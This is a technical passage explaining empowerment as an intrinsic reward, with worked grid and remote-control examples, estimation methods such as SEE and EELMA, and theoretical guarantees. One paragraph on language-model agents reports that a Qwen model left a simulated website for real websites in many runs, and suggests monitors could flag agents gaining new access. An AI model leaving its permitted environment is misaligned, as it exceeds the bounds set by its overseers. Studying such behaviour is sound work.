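In the first round, leaving the remote alone scores 0.415 and pressing scores 0.208. Their average, weighted by the action probabilities, is the current mutual information of 0.311 bits. Since pressing has the lower score, its probability falls from 50% to 46.4%, then to 44.1% and 42.6% in the next two rounds, and continues towards 40%. At 40% both actions score 0.322, so multiplying by the scores no longer changes the probabilities.

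A reliable switch between the two channels would give the agent an empowerment of 1 bit. A television that changed channel at random, whatever the agent did, would give it 0 bits, although a reward for surprise would be 1 bit for every change. The half-working remote falls in between, at 0.322 bits, because the agent has some influence over what it sees. Two to the power of 0.322 is 1.25, so the remote gives the agent the equivalent of 1.25 clearly distinct choices, compared with two for the switch.

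Noise thus lowers empowerment to the extent that it blurs the agent's influence. This protects against the noisy-TV problem, but not completely. If an agent could operate four such remotes at once, each with its own television, their capacities would add up to 1.29 bits, and the agent would prefer this room to one with a single switch that always works.

### What the number depends on

The horizon can be too short or too long. One-step empowerment is 2.32 bits in the middle of a locked 3-by-3 room, the same as in an open field. At eight steps, the agent in the 5-by-5 grid can get from any cell to any other, so every cell has 4.64 bits. Salge and his colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", in which an agent that can do everything has no reason to prefer one state to another. They leave open how to choose the right amount of power and perception.

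A longer horizon does not remove bad options from the count. In a small example from Jung and colleagues, an agent has two actions, one that keeps it where it is and one that sends it to a state it can never leave. Of the 32 possible five-step sequences, 31 end in that state. Equal probabilities would give 0.20 bits, but empowerment stays at 1 bit because the best probabilities give half the weight to the one sequence that keeps the agent in place. Getting trapped therefore counts as much as staying. The agent still has a reason to avoid the trap, since its empowerment there is zero.

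Empowerment measures only the influence that an agent can perceive, so it depends on the agent's sensor as well as on the horizon. Klyubin and colleagues showed this by placing a box in the middle of an unlimited grid and computing five-step empowerment around it. With no box, the agent can reach 61 cells from any starting point, which gives 5.93 bits. A fixed box blocks some paths and lowers the value nearby to as little as 5.86 bits. If the agent can push the box and see where it is, empowerment near the box rises to as much as 7.79 bits, or about 221 distinguishable combinations of the agent's position and the box's. If the agent can push the box but not see it, empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere, the same as with no box.

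Measuring empowerment also requires deciding which differences between outcomes count. Klyubin and his colleagues ask in their companion paper whether turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right. The two actions have the same outcome if only the page in view counts, but different outcomes if the feeling of the hand moving counts too. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes the choice explicit with a "sensor" that selects the parts of the future state the agent seeks to control. A careless choice can make the measure useless. If the sensor in the 5-by-5 grid also recorded every action the agent had taken, all 25 two-step sequences would be distinguishable from every cell, and the corner would have the same empowerment as the centre.

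When positions and speeds vary continuously, an agent with no noise and perfectly precise sensors could tell apart infinitely many outcomes, so its empowerment would be infinite. The designer therefore has to assume some noise, and the result depends on how much. A designer can build a good deal of knowledge about the task into the choice of horizon, sensor and noise level, even though Klyubin and his colleagues call empowerment universal and its formula is the same for a bacterium and a robot.

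### Potential and effective empowerment

An agent in the centre of the grid could reach many cells, but if it always stays put, its actions carry no information. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) distinguish potential from effective empowerment, and credit the distinction to earlier work by Philippe Capdepuy. *Potential empowerment*, the 2005 measure, is the most influence the agent could have from a given state, whatever it then does. *Effective empowerment* is the influence the agent actually has from that state under a particular set of behaviours.

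Their definitions use *skills*, policies that the agent selects with a label z. Effective empowerment is the mutual information I(Z; S₊ | s) between a label drawn uniformly at random and a later state S₊. Suppose an agent in the centre of the grid has two skills, "go left" and "go right", and S₊ is the cell it occupies one step later. Its effective empowerment is 1 bit. With four skills, one for each direction, it is 2 bits, and adding "stay" raises it to 2.32 bits, which is the cell's potential empowerment. If all five labels made the agent stay, its effective empowerment would be 0 bits, while the cell's potential empowerment would still be 2.32 bits.

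The two measures also lead to different behaviour. Ji and colleagues describe a hill that is easier to descend than to climb. An agent that uses potential empowerment as its reward climbs to the top, where the most routes are open, and stays there. An agent that maximises effective empowerment from the top learns a set of distinct ways down and keeps using them. The phrase "maximises empowerment" could describe either agent.

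Ji and colleagues change the original definition in two ways. First, they measure the later state at a random time whose distribution depends on the discount factor γ. At γ = 0.9, that state is nine steps ahead on average, and nearer states weigh more than distant ones. Second, they let a skill react to what the agent sees along the way, which a fixed sequence of actions can't do. With the half-working remote, two fixed steps are no better than one, because pressing twice is as random as pressing once. An agent that looks at the screen after the first press can stop if channel 2 has appeared and press again if it hasn't. It then gets channel 2 three times out of four, and the capacity rises from 0.322 to 0.558 bits. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses a related measure called directed information to point out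 that feedback can never lower the maximum, because a policy that can react to feedback can also ignore it.

### Mazes, sensors and a taxi

The first studies computed empowerment for simple worlds whose rules the researchers knew exactly. Klyubin and colleagues mapped a 10-by-10 maze with internal walls, in which the agent had the same five actions as in the grid above. One-step empowerment ranged from 1 bit in dead ends to 2.32 bits in open cells. Five-step empowerment ranged from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, or from 11 to about 46 reachable cells. Cells with high ten-step empowerment tended to have a short average distance to the rest of the maze, even though the calculation included only ten moves. This relationship was rough and was shown in only one maze. They note that it would not hold if a predator entered the maze, because the agent would have no influence after being eaten, so cells near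 the predator would lose empowerment however central they were.

In the companion paper, Klyubin and colleagues used empowerment to design an agent's body. The agent lived on a grid with a signal source at the centre, and its sensor detected which of up to 20 nearby points had the strongest signal. An evolutionary algorithm arranged these points to maximise four-step empowerment. Near the source, the best sensors measured roughly the agent's distance and direction from it. Further out, they measured only the direction, although the algorithm was not programmed to make this switch.

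Jung and his colleagues applied empowerment to the taxi problem, a standard test for reinforcement learning. A taxi on a 5-by-5 grid has to collect a passenger from one of four marked places and deliver them to another, and its moves go astray 20% of the time. They computed the three-step empowerment of all 500 states without using any reward for deliveries. Empowerment was generally higher in the middle of the grid than in the corners. It also rose around a waiting passenger and, once the passenger was on board, around the destination, because picking up or dropping off gave the taxi another way to affect its environment. Part of the rise at the destination came from the set-up, in which a delivery moved the taxi back to the centre and brought a new passenger.

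### Swinging up a pendulum without a task reward

The same paper extended empowerment from grids to simulated physical systems. The first was a one-metre pole hanging from a motor too weak to lift it directly, so the agent had to swing it back and forth to build up speed. The agent had a model of the physics but no reward for raising the pole. It could choose among five levels of torque every 0.2 seconds. At each step it predicted the state each torque would lead to, computed that state's three-step empowerment from all 125 possible torque sequences, and chose the torque that led to the highest value.

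The agent swung the pole up and balanced it for the rest of the 20-second run. Its movements were close to those of a controller explicitly optimised to reach the upright position as fast as possible. The agent probably favoured this position because gravity magnifies small differences in the push there, so different sequences of pushes soon lead to clearly different results, whereas gravity pulls a hanging pole back towards the same place.

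The second system was a bicycle that counted as fallen once it leaned more than 12 degrees. After a fall, no action had any effect, so empowerment was zero. With a three-step horizon, the agent kept the bicycle up for 20 seconds from a wide range of starting leans and roll speeds, and many of its failures began in positions no rider could have recovered from. The third was the *acrobot*, two linked rods that resemble a gymnast on a high bar, with a motor only at the hips. With a five-step horizon, the agent swung up into a handstand and held it.

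These results are striking for a method with no task reward, but besides supplying the physics, the researchers chose the horizon, the noise and the length of a step for each task by trial and error. With too little noise, every action sequence appeared to have a distinct result, and with too much, the results became hard to tell apart. For the acrobot, they also added a "balance" action derived from the equations for a handstand. It worked only very close to the handstand, so the agent still had to find its own way up.

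The tasks also suited empowerment. Jung and colleagues observe that in each task the agent does well by staying "alive", and that the position people would choose as the goal also gives the agent many options. They concede that empowerment would fail if the task were to hold the pole at a slant or to reach an arbitrary cell of a maze.

In a final experiment, the agent had to learn the pendulum's physics while acting. It settled into good behaviour after 3 attempts of 500 steps each. RMAX, a standard method that explores unfamiliar states systematically, took between 23 and 165 attempts, depending on how finely it divided up the possible positions and speeds. RMAX ended up somewhat better at the task, although only it was given a reward for the task. The agent's speed was not due to empowerment alone. Its model generalised from a few examples to similar situations, while RMAX had to visit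 each small region separately. The agent also gave extra value to actions with uncertain results, and this bonus, rather than empowerment, sent it to unfamiliar places. Salge and his colleagues say that empowerment is not designed for exploration. If an agent already has many options where it is, empowerment gives it no reason to leave, even if it knows little about the world.

### Why exact computation breaks down

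The number of action sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. With five actions, there are 125 sequences of three steps, 3,125 of five steps and about 9.8 million of ten. In a small grid without noise, a program can avoid listing them all by merging sequences that lead to the same cell. With noise, two sequences rarely have exactly the same distribution of outcomes, so few can be merged.

The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm then compares the outcomes of every sequence with those of every other. In the version that Jung and colleagues used, the number of operations per round is proportional to the number of random samples drawn for each sequence times the square of the number of sequences. For the pendulum, with 125 sequences and 200 samples for each, that is about 3 million operations per round. With ten steps it would be about 2 × 10¹⁶, and the agent would have to repeat the calculation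 for each state it might enter next.

Having more actions makes empowerment harder to compute, even at short horizons. A robot arm with seven joints and five levels of torque for each has 78,125 possible actions at every step, and about 6 billion two-step sequences. Salge and his colleagues describe an early remedy that keeps only the few short sequences that contribute most to empowerment and builds longer ones from the states where those sequences end. This extends the horizon, but the program still has to list all the short sequences first and know the probabilities of their outcomes.

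## Estimating and maximising empowerment in large environments

When an environment is too large to calculate empowerment exactly, researchers train a neural network to infer the agent's actions from their outcome. If the network infers them accurately, the actions must have affected the outcome, and its accuracy gives a lower bound on the mutual information between the two.

### Guessing the action from its outcome

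Mutual information is symmetric, so a program can measure how much an outcome reveals about the agent's actions instead of how much the actions reveal about the outcome:

I(A; S′ | s) = H(A | s) − H(A | S′, s)

Here s is the starting state, A is the action sequence and S′ is the state that follows it. The first term is easy to calculate because the agent sets the probabilities of its own actions. The second term is the uncertainty about A that remains once S′ is known. It is hard to calculate because it depends on the true probability of each action sequence given the outcome, which in turn depends on the rules of the environment.

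The solution is to replace the true probabilities with a network's guesses. The network, called the *decoder*, sees the states before and after and gives each sequence a probability q(a | s′, s). Its surprise is −log₂ q for the sequence that the agent really carried out. On average, no guesser can be less surprised than one that uses the true probabilities. The decoder's average surprise is therefore at least as large as the true remaining uncertainty, and subtracting it from H(A | s) gives an answer that is either right or too low:

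I(A; S′ | s) ≥ H(A | s) + average of log₂ q(A | S′, s)

This is the *variational lower bound*. The agent can estimate the right-hand side from its own experience, without knowing the rules of the world. Training the decoder brings the bound closer to the true mutual information. Adjusting the action probabilities raises the mutual information towards its maximum, which is the empowerment.

For example, suppose the agent presses the half-working remote control 40% of the time, so its choice has an entropy of 0.971 bits. If the television ends up on channel 2, the agent must have pressed, and if it ends up on channel 1, the probability that the agent pressed is 25%. A decoder that has learned these probabilities has an average surprise of 0.649 bits, so the bound is 0.971 − 0.649 = 0.322 bits, which is the true value. A half-trained decoder that assigns a 50% probability to a press whenever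 the television shows channel 1 has an average surprise of 0.8 bits, which lowers the bound to 0.171 bits even though the remote works as well as before. A decoder that assigns high probability to the wrong action can push the bound below zero.

### Empowerment from images

*Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) took this bound from earlier work by David Barber and Felix Agakov and used it to build the first deep-learning version of empowerment. The decoder predicts the action sequence one action at a time, so the program never has to list every sequence. For a given decoder, the best action probabilities favour sequences that the decoder can recover from their outcomes. Calculating those probabilities exactly would again require a sum over every sequence, so another network learns to approximate the logarithm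 of the sum, which is the empowerment estimate up to a constant factor. Computation then grows linearly with the horizon instead of exponentially.

They first tested the method in rooms with at most 400 states, where they could also run the exact calculation. The networks received each room only as a 20 by 20 pixel image, and the horizon was five steps. The exact and approximate maps peaked in the same places, such as the middle of a large room and the area near the doors between two rooms. In the two-room world, the estimates followed the exact values closely (R² = 0.90) and were about 0.12 bits too low on average.

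Other experiments used worlds with too many states for the exact method. In one, lava flowed through a maze and the agent could lay bricks. By choosing the action with the highest expected empowerment at each step, it walled off a corridor and kept the lava out. In another, empowerment was highest near a key until the agent picked it up, and then near the door that the key opened. In a simulated 3D world, the agent learned to escape a predator. These tests show that the agent behaved sensibly, but without exact values for comparison, they don't show that its empowerment estimates were accurate.

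Mohamed and Rezende argued that designers don't have to choose what an agent should perceive if it works from images. This is plausible in a small maze, where almost everything in the picture matters, but in larger worlds designers still have to make that choice.

### Learning skills that a classifier can tell apart

*Skill discovery* methods replace the fixed action sequence with a skill. The program draws a skill's label z at random, the policy acts on it, and a classifier tries to recover the label from the states that the agent reached. The policy earns

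log₂ q(z | states) − log₂ p(z)

where p(z) is the probability of drawing the label and q is the classifier's probability for it. With four equally likely skills, the reward is 2 bits if the classifier is certain and right, 1 bit if it gives the true label a probability of one half, and 0 if it can only guess. The policy thus learns to take each skill somewhere different, which makes the classifier's job easier. The average reward is the same lower bound as before, with skills in place of action sequences.

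The methods differ mainly in what the classifier takes as input. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to *The Geometry of Empowerment*, compares the best-known methods. In Variational Intrinsic Control (2017), the classifier receives the states where the skill began and ended. In DIAYN ("Diversity Is All You Need", 2019), it receives the states that the skill visits.

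With either kind of classifier, the reward stops growing as soon as the skills are easy to tell apart, even if they have barely left the starting point. Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, instead made each skill a direction. A network φ turns every state into a vector, and a step from s to s′ earns

z · (φ(s′) − φ(s))

If φ(s) were the agent's position on a map and z pointed east, the agent would receive a reward of 1 for a step of length 1 to the east, 0 for one to the north and −1 for one to the west. It would therefore gain by continuing to travel east. METRA needs a constraint on φ because otherwise the network could increase the reward without limit by scaling up φ.

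*Can a MISL Fly?* (Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues, 2024) simplifies this procedure with a method called *contrastive successor features*. The method trains φ so that each movement matches the skill that produced it better than it matches other skills drawn at random. A second network predicts the total discounted movement after an action, and the policy chooses actions for which this total points along z.

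All these methods maximise effective empowerment, usually from a fixed starting point. They don't make the agent look for states with high potential empowerment. Suppose an agent always starts in the corner of the 5-by-5 grid and each skill lasts one step. The agent can learn three skills with distinct outcomes, for an empowerment of 1.58 bits. From the centre it could learn five, for 2.32 bits, but it isn't rewarded for going there. With longer skills the agent would learn to reach the centre, among many other destinations, but it would get no more reward for going there than for going to the opposite corner.

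### Rewarding good starting points

Ji and colleagues use skill discovery as a measuring instrument. If an agent can carry out many distinguishable skills from a state, that state must have high potential empowerment. Their method, SEE (for "Skills Estimate Empowerment"), trains two policies together. The *skill policy* carries out skills, and the *potential policy* looks for states from which the skills work well. Each round of training goes as follows:

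1. Start a new episode and let the potential policy act for 100 steps.
2. Draw a random skill and let the skill policy carry it out from wherever the agent now is, until the episode ends.
3. Train the classifier to recover the skill from an earlier state and a later one.
4. Reward the skill policy according to how well the classifier recovers the skill.
5. Estimate the empowerment of each state by averaging the predicted skill reward from that state over eight random skills, and use this estimate as the potential policy's reward.

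The mid-episode switch makes the agent practise its skills in the places the potential policy finds. When Ji and colleagues removed the switch and trained both policies from the same starting state, the skills still worked there, but the potential policy no longer reliably found good states.

The estimate is at most the effective empowerment of the current skills, which is at most the potential empowerment of the state. It can therefore be far too low where the agent still lacks skill. For example, a piano would add nothing to the estimate for an agent that has not learned to play. The potential policy might then avoid the piano, so the agent would never learn to play it.

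Ji and colleagues tested SEE on simulated robots. In a walled arena, a four-legged "ant" walked to the middle and stayed there, and its skills took it from there in all directions. When the classifier received only the position of a ball, the ant walked up to the ball and used its skills to kick it in different directions. A gripper moved behind three blocks and used its skills to knock them about.

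Neither Mohamed and Rezende's 2015 method nor LatentGCE, a 2021 method that estimates empowerment from a simplified model of the world, did this consistently. Both comparisons used new implementations because the original researchers had not published complete code. The new implementation of the 2015 method also failed to find the upright position of a pendulum, and an earlier study had reported the same failure.

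### Shelters and tools in Crafter

Crafter is a two-dimensional survival game modelled on Minecraft. The player gathers materials such as wood and stone, makes tools, eats, drinks, sleeps, and fights zombies and skeletons. The player sees only the area around it. Researchers usually score a player by how many of 22 achievements it unlocks, such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe. Ji and colleagues used Craftax-Classic, a fast version with 17 actions, in which the agent receives 1,345 numbers at each step instead of an image.

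The agent unlocked 7 to 8 achievements per episode without any reward from the game. The best earlier exploration method without a task reward unlocked about 5.5, a figure from the paper that introduced C-TeC. Ji and colleagues say both results came from one billion training steps. However, their settings run to two billion steps and add 0.9 uncounted simulator steps for every counted one, so the comparison may favour their method.

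In one episode, the potential policy collected wood, built a crafting table and made a wooden sword. From that point, different skills led the agent to make a pickaxe, plant a sapling, collect stone, build a furnace, sleep or defeat an enemy. Early in training, agents surrounded themselves with plants and crafting tables when enemies appeared at night. They also learned to dodge and kill zombies and skeletons. Ji and colleagues report that an agent rewarded only for staying alive learned to survive but did not learn the more complex crafting.

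Most of these examples each come from a single training run. In the building example, pictures from the other four runs also show structures, but the researchers chose which episodes to show. They did not measure how often agents built shelters or whether the shelters kept them alive.

The classifier's inputs also affect what these results mean. In Crafter, its only input was twelve numbers describing the agent's inventory. Ji and colleagues left out health, hunger and thirst because an agent could otherwise gain empowerment by learning to lower its own health on demand. This is sensible, but using only the inventory gives the agent a direct reason to gather materials and make tools. Placing a plant or a table also changes the inventory, so some of the building may be a by-product of learning to control the inventory. Survival is a less direct result, since the agent has to stay alive to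 change its inventory.

### How the estimate can go wrong

A lower bound can be loose because the decoder or the skills are poor, and some bounds also have a ceiling. A classifier is commonly trained to pick the true answer from among random alternatives. With eight candidates in total, the estimate can't exceed log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so states with 5 and 8 bits of empowerment would look the same. Estimates are likely to be furthest below the true values in unfamiliar states, where the networks have had the least training. This can change which states the agent prefers, whereas an equal underestimate everywhere would not.

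A more serious problem can arise even when the bound is accurate. Suppose the ant learns 1,024 skills that each leave one leg joint at a slightly different angle while the ant stays in place. In a simulator without noise, an accurate enough classifier could tell them all apart, and the mutual information would be 10 bits, compared with only 2 bits for four skills that carry the ant to the four corners of the arena.

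SEE's usual classifier compares states through the difference φ(s′) − φ(s), as METRA does. When Ji and colleagues replaced it with a more flexible network in their experiments, the ant's estimated empowerment went up but its behaviour got worse. In the version with a ball, the ball reached only 280 of the arena's 576 squares during training, compared with 539 with the usual classifier, and the skills barely moved it.

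In the robot tasks, the researchers limited the problem by adding random noise to the classifier's input, which hides very small differences. They could also restrict the input to certain variables, as they did with the ball and the inventory. These remedies depend on the designer's view of which differences matter.

The best type of classifier also varied by task. The definition of empowerment calls for one that measures how much a skill reveals about the future from a particular starting state. This version worked best in Crafter, but in the first ant task it rewarded tiny movements. A version trained on any pair of earlier and later states from the same episode worked better for the ant, but in Crafter its empowerment estimates collapsed even though the agent unlocked many achievements. The first version also has to copy the state of the game and try new skills from the copy, which is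 impossible with a physical robot.

SEE turns the classifier's raw score into a lower bound by subtracting a term that depends on the scores of other random skills. This term discourages exploration, so Ji and colleagues introduced it gradually between 30% and 80% of the way through training. Agents unlocked far fewer achievements when the term was in place from the start. They unlocked the most, more than nine, when it was left out entirely, but the reward then no longer estimated empowerment. It is therefore hard to know how much of the success in Crafter to credit to empowerment itself.

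### Estimating empowerment from recorded data

SEE needs hundreds of millions of steps of new experience. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Garg, Myers and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates potential empowerment from existing recordings. This is difficult because the recordings contain states and actions but no skill labels for a classifier to recover.

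Their method starts with 50 empty skills and learns to predict which states each would lead to. It can learn this from single recorded steps, even if no recording follows a skill from beginning to end, because the discounted future from one state consists of that state, with a weight of 1 − γ, and the future from the next state, with a weight of γ. The method then adjusts the skill policy to make the 50 predicted futures easier to tell apart, with a penalty for straying too far from the recorded actions. The empowerment estimate is the mutual information between the skill and the predicted future, which is at most log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits. Prediction errors can make this estimate too high or too low.

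Garg and colleagues tried this on OGBench, a collection of simulated robot tasks with recorded data. The estimate was highest around the ball in the soccer task and at the junctions of a maze. It fell at the entrances to teleporters that sent the agent to a random exit. The estimate also fell when a robot arm lifted a block, because the gripper had to stay closed to hold it. These patterns make sense, but the researchers judged them by eye because they couldn't calculate the true empowerment. Four existing estimators that they adapted to recorded data did worse. One gave almost every state the maximum value, and another produced practically unbounded values.

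The penalty for departing from the recorded actions can distort the empowerment estimate if it is too large. In one set of soccer recordings, the ant almost always dribbled when it was near the ball. With a penalty ten times the usual size, every skill also dribbled there, and the estimate was low at the ball's position.

Garg and colleagues then used the frozen estimate to help new agents reach goals. They gave each action a bonus based on the highest empowerment the agent reached at any point in the episode, before or after the action. The agent therefore lost nothing by moving on, whereas adding empowerment directly to the reward could have kept it at a junction. The bonus shrank to zero by halfway through training.

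They tested nine combinations of task and recorded data, with five runs of each. The bonus improved on the same agent without a bonus in five combinations and made little difference in the other four. It also helped on several tasks when they added it to random network distillation. However, they reported the best of three bonus strengths for each combination, which gave the agent with the bonus an advantage over the one without. The results suggest that empowerment can usefully guide exploration, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

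### Measuring language-model agents

Researchers can also use empowerment to evaluate an agent rather than to reward it. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) proposes it as a measure of general ability that doesn't require anyone to write and score tasks. The paper measures the effective empowerment of single actions, meaning how much an action reveals about a later state, averaged over the states the agent visits.

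Text makes this difficult because different sentences can describe the same state. A program that counts distinct sentences would treat "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" as two states. The method, EELMA, therefore converts text into vectors that are similar when the meanings are similar. It trains one network to match the current observation with later observations from the same run, and another to match the current observation and action with those later observations. The difference between their scores estimates how much information the action adds about later observations. Each network maximises a lower bound, but the difference between two lower bounds is not itself a lower bound, so the estimate can be too high, too low or negative.

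Song and colleagues could calculate empowerment directly in a text-based grid and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. EELMA's estimates ranked states in nearly the same order as the direct calculation, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. When they reworded the descriptions in the grid, EELMA's typical error was 0.05 bits, compared with 0.30 for counting. Agents in the grid that could not reason in writing before acting had an empowerment of 0.01 bits, compared with 0.19 for those that could, and earned less reward.

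They then tested four models on WebArena, a set of simulated websites. On three of the four sites, empowerment rose with the discounted reward, which is higher when an agent finishes a task in fewer steps. It tracked the plain success rate less well, as the results for three of the models on the copy of Reddit show:

| Model | Success rate | Discounted reward | Estimated empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
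| GPT-4o-mini | 4.7% | 0.015 | 0.42 bits |
| GPT-4o | 14.2% | 0.054 | 0.71 bits |
| o3 | 17.1% | 0.032 | 0.39 bits |

The model that completed the most tasks had the lowest empowerment of the three. Across all 16 combinations of model and website, the rank correlation between empowerment and discounted reward was only 0.39, though simpler measures of the variety in an agent's behaviour reached at most 0.16.

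Some of the failures resemble the ant's tiny movements. The fourth model, Qwen2.5-32B, left the simulated Reddit for real websites in 40% of its runs, which raised its empowerment without helping it finish the tasks. In a customer-service test, larger Qwen models had higher empowerment on airline tasks (0.59, 0.71 and 0.74 bits, from smallest to largest). On retail tasks, where all three models failed at least 93% of the time, empowerment fell with model size. The smaller models invented many kinds of invalid command, each of which produced a different error message, so their actions influenced what they saw next only by changing which error appeared.

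The measure may be more useful for spotting important moments. Song and colleagues removed the automatic login from WebArena's shop-administration site, so the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page. GPT-4o logged in during 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details had an average estimated empowerment of 0.27 bits, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones, although nobody had told the program that logging in mattered. A monitor could in principle use such jumps to notice when an agent gains access to something new. However, the evidence comes from one site and one model, and the other configurations they tried never logged in.

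## Whether these rewards lead to adaptable and well-informed agents

Seeking control or novelty before a task arrives is useful only if it leaves the agent better prepared for the task. It could do this by putting the agent in a position to do many things or by teaching it how its world works.

### The corkscrew hypothesis

Salge and colleagues present empowerment as a measure of preparedness, in the sense that most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even when they have no bottle to open. Their "AI Empowerment Hypothesis" is that an agent seeking empowerment, without any task, will behave in ways that help with a range of tasks. Jung and colleagues similarly hoped that intrinsic motivation in general would lead an agent to acquire abilities it could later use to pursue a goal.

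Salge and colleagues pointed to successes such as pole balancing but did not claim to have proved the hypothesis. They noted one clear exception, that an agent seeking empowerment won't look for a goal that offers few options. They left open when seeking empowerment would help with a task specified later.

Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*. They trained policies first on a discounted form of empowerment and then on a task, and report that the policies learned a variety of tasks faster. This is encouraging, but the result only covers the tasks they tested, and predicting what will happen with other tasks requires a theory.

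### Empowerment as the width of the reachable future

Ji and colleagues, in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, supply part of one. It uses the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how badly a prediction q fits outcomes that really have the probabilities p:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p log₂ (p/q)

This divergence is the average extra surprise from believing q instead of p. Someone who mistakes a two-headed coin for a fair one gets 1 bit of surprise from every toss, while someone who knows it has two heads gets none, so the divergence is 1 bit.

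Now imagine an observer who knows where an agent is but not which policy it will follow. Each policy gives its own probabilities p for the agent's later state, and the observer has to settle on a single prediction q. Ji and colleagues prove that the potential empowerment of a state s is the smallest worst-case divergence the observer can achieve:

E(s) = min over q of [max over reachable p of KL(p‖q)]

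In geometric terms, the best q is the centre of the set of reachable futures, and empowerment is the radius of that set.

For the half-working remote control, the observer's best prediction is 80% for channel 1 and 20% for channel 2. The divergence is 0.322 bits whether or not the agent presses. This equals the empowerment found earlier with a different method.

The equality is a standard fact about channel capacity, which Ji and colleagues apply to everything an agent could do from a given state. It still holds with noise and in continuous spaces, where counting reachable cells no longer works. They conclude that highly empowered states are "central", in the sense that the futures reachable from them are far apart, though such a state need not be in the middle of the map.

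A 5-by-5 grid with walls from Ji and colleagues illustrates the difference. The agent starts at the bottom of a hallway, and a key at the top opens areas that it otherwise can't enter. Ji and colleagues estimated the empowerment of every state from the known rules and trained an agent with these values as its only reward. Although it had no reward for opening anything, the agent went up the hallway, picked up the key, and then settled in the middle cell of the grid. It would have had fewer possible futures in the same cell without the key.

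### Why doorways score highly

Empowerment can also be interpreted as a measure of time saved. Suppose an agent in the centre of an open grid has five one-step skills, one for each direction and one for staying put. If it picks a skill at random and returns to the centre after each attempt, it needs five attempts on average to reach the cell on its left. If it always uses "go left", it needs one. The saving, measured as a logarithm, is log₂ 5 − log₂ 1 = 2.32 bits, which is the one-step empowerment of the centre. Ji and colleagues prove that in any world with separate states, empowerment is the average saving of this kind under the best set of skills.

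An agent in a doorway between two rooms has much to gain from committing to a direction, because its first steps decide which room it ends up in. Ji and colleagues computed empowerment in 8-by-8 grids with a gap in a wall. With γ = 0.95, an average horizon of 19 steps, empowerment was high at the gap wherever the gap was. With γ = 0.5, an average horizon of one step, it was high at a gap in the middle of the wall, but when the gap was in a corner, the high values were in the middle of each side instead. The formula for time saved applies to every state, so it alone does not single out doorways. The evidence that doorways score highly comes from these small grids and from earlier maps like those of Mohamed and Rezende.

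### A guarantee for randomly chosen tasks

A separate theorem links intrinsic rewards to later tasks. It concerns an agent that has learned a set of skills and is in some state. Each state is then assigned a task reward, drawn independently from the same normal distribution centred on zero. The agent sees the task rewards and picks the skill with the highest average reward. Let J be the chosen skill's average reward, averaged over many draws of the task rewards. An agent with no control has a J of zero, because the task rewards are negative as often as positive.

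For worlds with a finite number of states, Ji and colleagues prove that

J ≥ 0.34 × I

where I is the mutual information in bits between the skill and the later state. With the best possible skills, I is the potential empowerment of the state, so every extra bit of empowerment raises the minimum benefit that the agent can count on.

A junction with several exits, each always leading to its own room, shows how generous the guarantee is. In the paper's units, the variance of each room's reward equals the number of rooms, so dividing one room into two identical halves doesn't change the answer.

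| Exits | Empowerment | Guaranteed J | Actual J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 bit | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 2 bits | 0.69 | 2.06 |
| 16 | 4 bits | 1.37 | 7.06 |

The guarantee falls further below the actual J as the number of exits grows. It is also weak when control is poor. If each of four exits led to its intended room only 32.5% of the time and to each of the others 22.5%, the actual J would be about 0.21 and the guarantee only 0.007. Ji and colleagues find the same pattern in their own examples and conclude that the bound is most informative for agents with strong control over a few distinct outcomes.

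The theorem covers only the choice among skills the agent already has, whereas Schneider and colleagues measured how fast the agent could learn new ones.

### Where the guarantee fails

A higher minimum doesn't imply a higher actual benefit, so empowerment can rank two states in the wrong order. In Ji and colleagues' example, one state has two options that always work. Another has three options, each of which reaches its own target with probability 23/30 and each of the other two targets with probability 7/60. The first state has 1 bit of empowerment and the second has only 0.57 bits, yet J is 0.80 for the first and 0.95 for the second. The third option makes it more likely that something good is available, and an occasional miss loses only part of the benefit. Overlapping outcomes reduce mutual information much more steeply than they reduce J.

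These numbers depend partly on the choice of units, which gives the rewards a variance of 3 when there are three targets and 2 when there are two. With equal variances, the two clean options come out slightly ahead, at 0.564 standard deviations against 0.550. But the point still holds with a small change to the example. If each of the three options reaches its intended target 80% of the time and each of the other targets 10% of the time, the three options are ahead at 0.592, with an empowerment of only 0.66 bits.

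In continuous spaces the guarantee fails completely. Suppose an agent has 1,024 skills. Each takes it in one step to a different point, where it then stays, and all the points are within a millimetre of the same spot. With γ = 0.9 and perfect sensors, the agent's empowerment is 9 bits. But in any task whose reward changes by at most 1 per metre, the average rewards of any two skills differ by at most 0.0018, so it hardly matters which skill the agent picks. If the skills instead cover a continuous range of such points, empowerment is infinite and the rewards still differ by at most 0.0018. The simulated ant whose skills barely moved it had the same problem.

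The guarantee also depends on rewards that favour no state over another. For example, a robot might be able to set a lamp in one room to any of 1,024 colours, or put a box in another room in one of two places. The lamp offers 10 bits of empowerment and the box 1 bit, so a robot seeking empowerment stays by the lamp. If every task it later receives is about the box, its skills with the lamp are worthless. Ji and colleagues prove that when rewards favour some states in this way, empowerment can be arbitrarily large while the benefit is zero.

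This last failure probably matters most in practice, because people who set tasks nearly always care about some things more than others. Restricting empowerment to the things that matter, as with the inventory in Crafter, requires knowing something about the tasks in advance. Ji and colleagues call their result a "partial answer" to Salge and colleagues' hypothesis. That description seems right, because empowerment prepares an agent for tasks drawn evenly from a world of separate states but, without further assumptions, is not guaranteed to prepare it for others.

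### When one agent's record can replace another's

A well-placed agent may still know little about its world. Viteri and colleagues ask whether an agent that maximises an intrinsic reward collects the most informative experience available. To compare what two policies learn, they compare the record each policy produces, which is the full list of its actions and observations.

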